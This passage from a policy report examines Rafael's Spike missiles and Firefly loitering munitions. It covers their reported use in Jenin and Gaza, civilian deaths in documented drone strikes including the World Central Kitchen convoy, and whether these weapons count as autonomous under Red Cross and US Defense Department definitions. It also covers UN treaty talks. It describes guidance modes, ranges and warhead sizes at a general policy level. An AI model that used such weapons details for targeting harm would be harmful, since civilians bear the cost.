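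The Firefly's warhead is far too small to bring down a building, so the munitions probably destroyed the contents of rooms or set off the charges stored there. Ynet also reported the army's statement that the operation had killed no uninvolved Palestinians. This statement covers the whole raid, in which twelve Palestinians died, and relies on the army's own judgement of who was involved. It does not show whom, if anyone, the six Fireflies hit.

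Marmor would not tell Breaking Defense whether the weapon had been in Jenin, although in the same interview he called it "combat proven".

About two months later, the army itself said that it had hit a target in Jenin with a "Maoz", its name for the Firefly, Breaking Defense reported. By then it had trained several dozen operators in a three-week course. It wanted several in each infantry company and expected this to take years. The safety of bystanders depends mostly on operators understanding what they see on the tablet. Daniel Enis, the lieutenant in charge of the course, said that soldiers used to rifles had to learn this skill.

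Rafael confirmed on 7 July 2024 that the Firefly had been used in Gaza, according to Army Recognition's *Israeli Company Rafael Confirms Operational Use of Spike Firefly Miniature Loitering Munitions*. The evidence for its use in Jenin therefore comes from the army, directly and through the Israeli press. Both Rafael and press reports confirm its use in Gaza, but they give no dates, targets or casualty numbers.

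### Drone-launched missiles in Gaza, 2008–09

The most detailed study of civilian deaths from these missiles is *Precisely Wrong* (2009), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. It covers Israel's three-week offensive in Gaza, which began on 27 December 2008. Researchers visited the attack sites, interviewed witnesses, collected missile debris and reviewed medical records. They documented six attacks that killed 29 civilians, eight of them children.

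The deadliest attack killed twelve people near a college in Gaza City, including students waiting for a bus. Another killed nine people at a truck outside a metal workshop. A missile at a UN school killed three young men who had taken shelter there, and the other three attacks killed five children on rooftops. The researchers found no sign of Palestinian fighters in the immediate area of any of the six attacks at the time.

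Israel did not then admit to having armed drones, so Human Rights Watch had to infer which weapon was responsible. It concluded that the missile was most likely a Spike, based on witnesses who had heard or seen drones and on the small metal cubes the warheads had scattered. This inference is reasonable but is not proof, because helicopters can fire Spikes too.

The group blamed the people in charge. It argued that drone crews have good cameras, can wait before firing, and can steer a missile away if doubts arise after launch. The basic Spike has no data link, so crews cannot steer it away after launch, but the argument that they can wait before firing holds for every version.

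The Israeli army refused to meet the researchers and did not answer their written questions, but it did comment publicly on the truck strike. During the war it released drone video of the strike and said the men were loading Grad rockets. It later acknowledged that the load was oxygen tanks, which look similar from above, but maintained that its intelligence had been convincing and that four of the dead were Hamas operatives. Human Rights Watch counted all nine dead as civilians.

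In the truck case, the missile hit the truck the crew had chosen, but the crew was wrong about the cargo. Human Rights Watch has weaker evidence of what went wrong in the other five attacks, because debris and witnesses can establish where a missile landed and who was there, but not where the operator had aimed it. An operator watching a screen may have mistaken a child on a roof for a lookout, or a missile aimed elsewhere may have gone astray. The drone recordings would show which happened. Misidentification seems more likely, since three separate missiles hit children on roofs and tracking errors would tend to scatter.

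### The World Central Kitchen strikes

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone hit three cars of World Central Kitchen, a food aid charity, killing all seven aid workers in them. The Maple reported that the missile was "likely" a Spike. Weapons specialists who looked at photographs of the cars reached similar conclusions because the small holes in the roofs and the limited damage around them fit a light guided missile. The army acknowledged the strikes but did not name the missile in its published findings.

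Those findings came out four days later. By the army's account, the drone crew had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks that the cars were escorting. When the cars left a warehouse without the trucks, the crew mistook a passenger's bag for a rifle and decided that Hamas fighters were inside. The charity had cleared its movements with the army, but the information had not reached the people who ordered the strike. The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but the crew could not see it through the drone's camera in the dark. The crew fired three missiles within about four minutes. The army called the strike a grave mistake and a breach of its own procedures, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders.

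The inquiry was led by Yoav Har-Even, a former chief executive of Rafael. It cleared a missile that his former company had probably made, and someone without that connection should have led it. The Maple describes the killings as deliberate and reports that every country that lost citizens, except Canada, rejected the findings. Australia sent Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to review the case. He concluded in August 2024 that the Israeli army had not knowingly targeted the charity, and that confirmation bias had probably made the misidentification worse.

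Nobody disputes that the crew meant to hit the cars, but people disagree about whether the crew, or those who authorised the strikes, knew who was inside.

The pattern of the strikes supports the inquiry on the technical question, despite Har-Even's past. Three missiles in a row hit three cars from the same convoy, which ended up spread over more than two kilometres of road. A tracker that jumped to the wrong object would probably have caused a miss or a hit on a single wrong vehicle, so somebody almost certainly chose each target. The crew also had about two minutes between shots to reconsider, and aimed at the next car each time.

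## Are they autonomous weapons?

Under the two definitions that matter most here, the Spike missiles and the Firefly are not autonomous weapons in any mode Rafael has described, because a person picks each target. The L-Spike 4X could become an autonomous weapon if its software attacked targets it recognised without a person's approval.

### Two definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. According to its 2021 position, the weapon's sensors trigger the strike when they detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description such as the shape and heat of a tank. The person who launches the weapon therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when.

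The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may search for, track, identify and point out targets, as long as the operator decides which to attack.

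Neither definition is generally accepted, and international forums have not agreed on one (Congressional Research Service, 2026). People also routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised", according to Just Security, a law and policy site. The difference matters for Rafael's claims because, under the directive, an operator-supervised weapon is still autonomous. It can attack without a person's approval, even though a person can stop it. The Firefly falls outside the category because the soldier has to designate the target, not because it has an abort option.

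The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. That deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a new version, so the 2023 text still applies.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces, and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, while purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. The distinction could still matter to Rafael because it already sells the Spike NLOS to the US Army and is pitching the 4X to it.

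### The answer for each mode

The last two uses of the 4X in the table are hypothetical. Rafael says that a human keeps the decision.

| Weapon and mode | Red Cross definition | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Spike SR, fire-and-forget | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Spike LR2, fire, observe and update | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Spike ER2, steered by hand | Not autonomous | Probably outside the directive |
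| Spike NLOS, fired to coordinates, operator locks on in flight | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Firefly, including flight by waypoints | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| L-Spike 4X, operator approves each target the software finds | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| L-Spike 4X, sent against one particular tank column, software picks the tanks | Probably autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
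| L-Spike 4X, sent to attack any tank in an area | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The directive excludes munitions that the operator guides manually, and gives wire-guided munitions as an example. This exclusion probably covers an ER2 that an operator steers all the way to the target. An LR2 is not excluded merely because it trails a fibre, since the target tracker normally steers it.

A separate, lenient clause covers fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile can therefore search for its target on its own and still count as semi-autonomous, because the crew chose the time and place well.

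Spike doesn't need this leniency, because a person locks the tracker onto the target, either before launch or in flight. The operator performs a Spike's "lock-on after launch", but the directive's use of the term also covers missiles that lock on by themselves.

The two definitions classify a weapon fired at the tank column differently. Under the directive, the weapon is not autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, even if the weapon chooses which tank to hit. Under the Red Cross definition, that choice makes the weapon autonomous. A weapon ordered to hit "any tank of this model" would be autonomous under the directive too, because the order describes a general class rather than a specific group.

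### What happens when the link fails

If a 4X loses its data link after the operator has designated a target, it can carry on towards that target and remain semi-autonomous. If it loses the link earlier, it could ditch itself, or it could keep searching and attack the first thing it recognises, which would make it autonomous under both definitions. Rafael does not appear to have published which of these the 4X does.

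Armies have a strong reason to want weapons that can attack without a link to an operator. CSIS calls that link the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, most of which become useless when jamming or terrain cuts it. A customer whose missile already has automatic target recognition may well ask for permission to use that feature when the link is down. The change could be made entirely in software, so it would not be visible on the missile.

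The 2012 version of the directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets by themselves after losing communications. The 2023 version dropped that sentence. This weakens the policy less than it might seem, because a weapon with even one mode meant to work autonomously still counts as autonomous, as does an older weapon modified to work that way. If a weapon can't complete an attack as the operator intended, the directive also requires it to break off the attack or ask for further input. But a deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, which is when armies would be most likely to want an autonomous mode.

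CSIS wants the definition to cover targeting software as well as munitions, since software on a network can choose a target and send a weapon to it. This could matter for the sixth-generation NLOS, which can receive a picture of its target from elsewhere. If software rather than a soldier chose the tank in the picture, the missile itself would be no more autonomous than before. Even then, the proposed definition would exclude a system whose operator approves every match without really looking, because it covers only software that can select and engage without further human intervention.

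### The Harpy

The Harpy is a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries, another state-owned company. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar that matches its programming, without anyone designating that particular radar.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that many people regard the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, although it is unclear whether any army has fielded it in an autonomous mode. The Harpy easily fits the Red Cross definition, and it normally fits the directive's too, since a type of radar is a class of targets. A crew that knew of only one radar in the area could perhaps argue that the fire-and-forget clause applies, but that argument gets weaker the longer the Harpy searches.

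The Harpy and the Firefly are both loitering munitions, but the Harpy can choose its own target, while a soldier chooses the Firefly's. The term describes how a weapon flies and indicates very little about who chooses the target. The Spike SR can't loiter, yet its gunner has less control after launch than a Firefly operator does.

Autonomy is also a poor guide to the danger a weapon poses to civilians. The Harpy has a fairly easy recognition problem, because few civilians operate anything that resembles an air-defence radar. A Firefly operator may have to judge whether a man at a window is a fighter, a resident or someone trying to surrender. Bode and Watts similarly argue that software can reasonably classify an armoured vehicle as military, but that a person's status can change in ways a sensor can't see.

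### Does the operator really have control?

Bode (University of Southern Denmark) and Watts (Royal Holloway, London) wrote the fullest study of autonomy in loitering munitions. They used public sources to catalogue 24 types, which at least 16 states had acquired, and examined how armies had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Fourteen of the types were meant for use against people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in towns. Rafael describes the Firefly as suited to both uses.

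Bode and Watts accept that most loitering munitions have an operator who must authorise the strike, and that these can't be neatly classified as autonomous weapons. But they argue that the operator's control may be "more nominal than meaningful". Advertisements show a calm person at a screen, whereas a soldier who has just taken the munition out of his backpack is near the fighting, under stress and running a complicated system. If the software suggests a target, he may trust it too readily, a tendency found in earlier research on automation. They also suspect that many of these weapons have a latent ability to select and attack targets on their own, which an army under pressure might eventually switch on.

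This is a persuasive account of what could go wrong, but the catalogue is much weaker evidence of what happens in practice, because public sources mostly record what manufacturers and armies choose to say. Bode and Watts acknowledge this limit and ask states to release more, including how they train operators. Their finding on AI is also out of date. In 2023, they found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. By 2026, CSIS described automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine, and Rafael was advertising it on the 4X.

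The Firefly fits the argument about time better than the argument about understanding. Until the dive, its operator has far more time to decide than a rifleman usually gets. It is less clear whether he understands what he sees, and more time doesn't help much if he has already made up his mind. The crew that killed the World Central Kitchen workers had a live picture throughout and time to reconsider between missiles, and still attacked the wrong people.

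Another of their arguments applies badly to the Firefly. They say that loitering munitions can have "wide area effects", because at launch nobody knows where within the weapon's range the explosion will happen. That area is about 7 square kilometres for the Firefly, which has a 1.5 km range, about 79 for the L-Spike 1x and about 5,000 for the 4X. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a weapon that picks its own target, but not for a Firefly that attacks only what its operator has designated. A soldier who walks into a town with a rifle doesn't know whom he'll shoot at either, and what matters is whether he can identify his target when he fires.

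### What their proposals would do

Bode and Watts want a binding treaty. The table sets its main proposals against the Firefly.

| Proposal | Effect on the Firefly |
|---|---|
| Direct human assessment of each target, in real time | Little, since the soldier already does this |
| Limits on how long and how far a weapon may search | Little, given its short battery life and range |
| No autonomous weapons in populated areas | None, while a person designates the target |
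| No machine learning in targeting functions | Could ban an AI-based tracker |
| No use of autonomy to target people | Depends on whether tracking a designated person counts |

The ban on machine learning may be a mistake if it extends to tracking, one of the functions that worry Bode and Watts. If machine learning makes a tracker less likely to jump from a marked man to a bystander in a crowd, banning it would make the weapon more dangerous. Bode and Watts have a better case against machine-learning software that proposes whom to attack, because its errors are hard to predict and the operator may not catch them.

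Together, the proposals would hardly restrict a Firefly without machine learning, unless "autonomy" includes simple tracking. Yet the Firefly is a small explosive weapon for use against people in towns, which is one of the main problems the proposals are meant to address. Rules on autonomy can do little to limit that use. Limiting it would require rules on when soldiers may use such weapons among civilians, whether a person or a machine selects the target.

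### Small munitions among civilians

Rafael bases its case for the Firefly on the live picture and the option to abort. Israel has argued more broadly at the UN that more automation could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. Bode and Watts acknowledge that many military analysts also champion loitering munitions as precise, but point out that manufacturers profit from this reputation.

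The argument for using a Firefly instead of artillery is very strong. An ordinary 155 mm shell holds about 7 kg of explosive or more, around twenty times the weight of the 2018 Firefly's whole warhead. Unguided shells fired from long range often land more than a hundred metres from their target, and nobody can call one back. If an army is going to attack a sniper in an occupied apartment block anyway, the people next door are far better off if it uses a Firefly rather than artillery.

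The recall option also removes a reason to go through with a doubtful shot. A gunner who aborts an LR2 wastes an expensive missile, whereas a soldier who recalls a Firefly loses nothing. This is probably the weapon's best feature for bystanders, and Rafael would do well to emphasize it more.

But without a Firefly, an army would sometimes wait, send soldiers to look, or leave the man at the window alone rather than fire a shell. Total harm depends on the number of strikes as well as the harm from each one. If a Firefly strike does a tenth of the harm of a shell, the gain disappears once the army makes ten times as many strikes.

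There are reasons to expect more strikes. Rafael sells the L-Spike 1x as a way for a company commander to act without calling for outside support, so people outside the company who might have refused no longer have a say. After Jenin, the Israeli army considered using the Firefly for targeted killings, which have little to do with replacing artillery. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. These figures show that cheap munitions can multiply strikes, but they come from a full-scale war between armies, so we can infer little from them about how a raid on a refugee camp would change.

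According to the CSIS account, a typical mission with one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. One soldier can carry and fly a Firefly, which is convenient but may leave nobody beside him to question what he thinks he sees.

The Firefly probably reduces civilian harm where it replaces heavier weapons and increases it where it makes new strikes possible. The Israeli army could show which effect is larger by publishing how often its soldiers launched the weapon, how often they called it back and what they would otherwise have used, but it has not done so.

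### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for thirteen years, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider what Travers (2026) described in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* as a possible basis for a future instrument. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

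The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The talks broke down just before 5 a.m. on 21 November after Russia objected, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also reports that countries failed to agree on a mandate for a binding ban. The talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

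*UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) lists Israel among the opponents of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, along with Russia and the United States. It is a short article on a minor news site, but its account fits Israel's record. Israeli diplomats have long argued that the existing law of war is enough, and Israel abstained in 2023 when the General Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons. Israel's opposition probably didn't decide the outcome in November, since Russia's objections were sufficient.

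A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered most of Rafael's products. By 2025, the negotiators' working text defined such a weapon much as the Red Cross and the Pentagon do, as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. That definition excludes a Spike whose gunner marks the target and a Firefly whose soldier marks it on a tablet, but it would include a 4X that attacked whatever it recognised after losing its link. Israel therefore has little to lose from such a treaty over the Spikes it has used for decades, but more to lose over the loitering missiles that Rafael now wants to sell.
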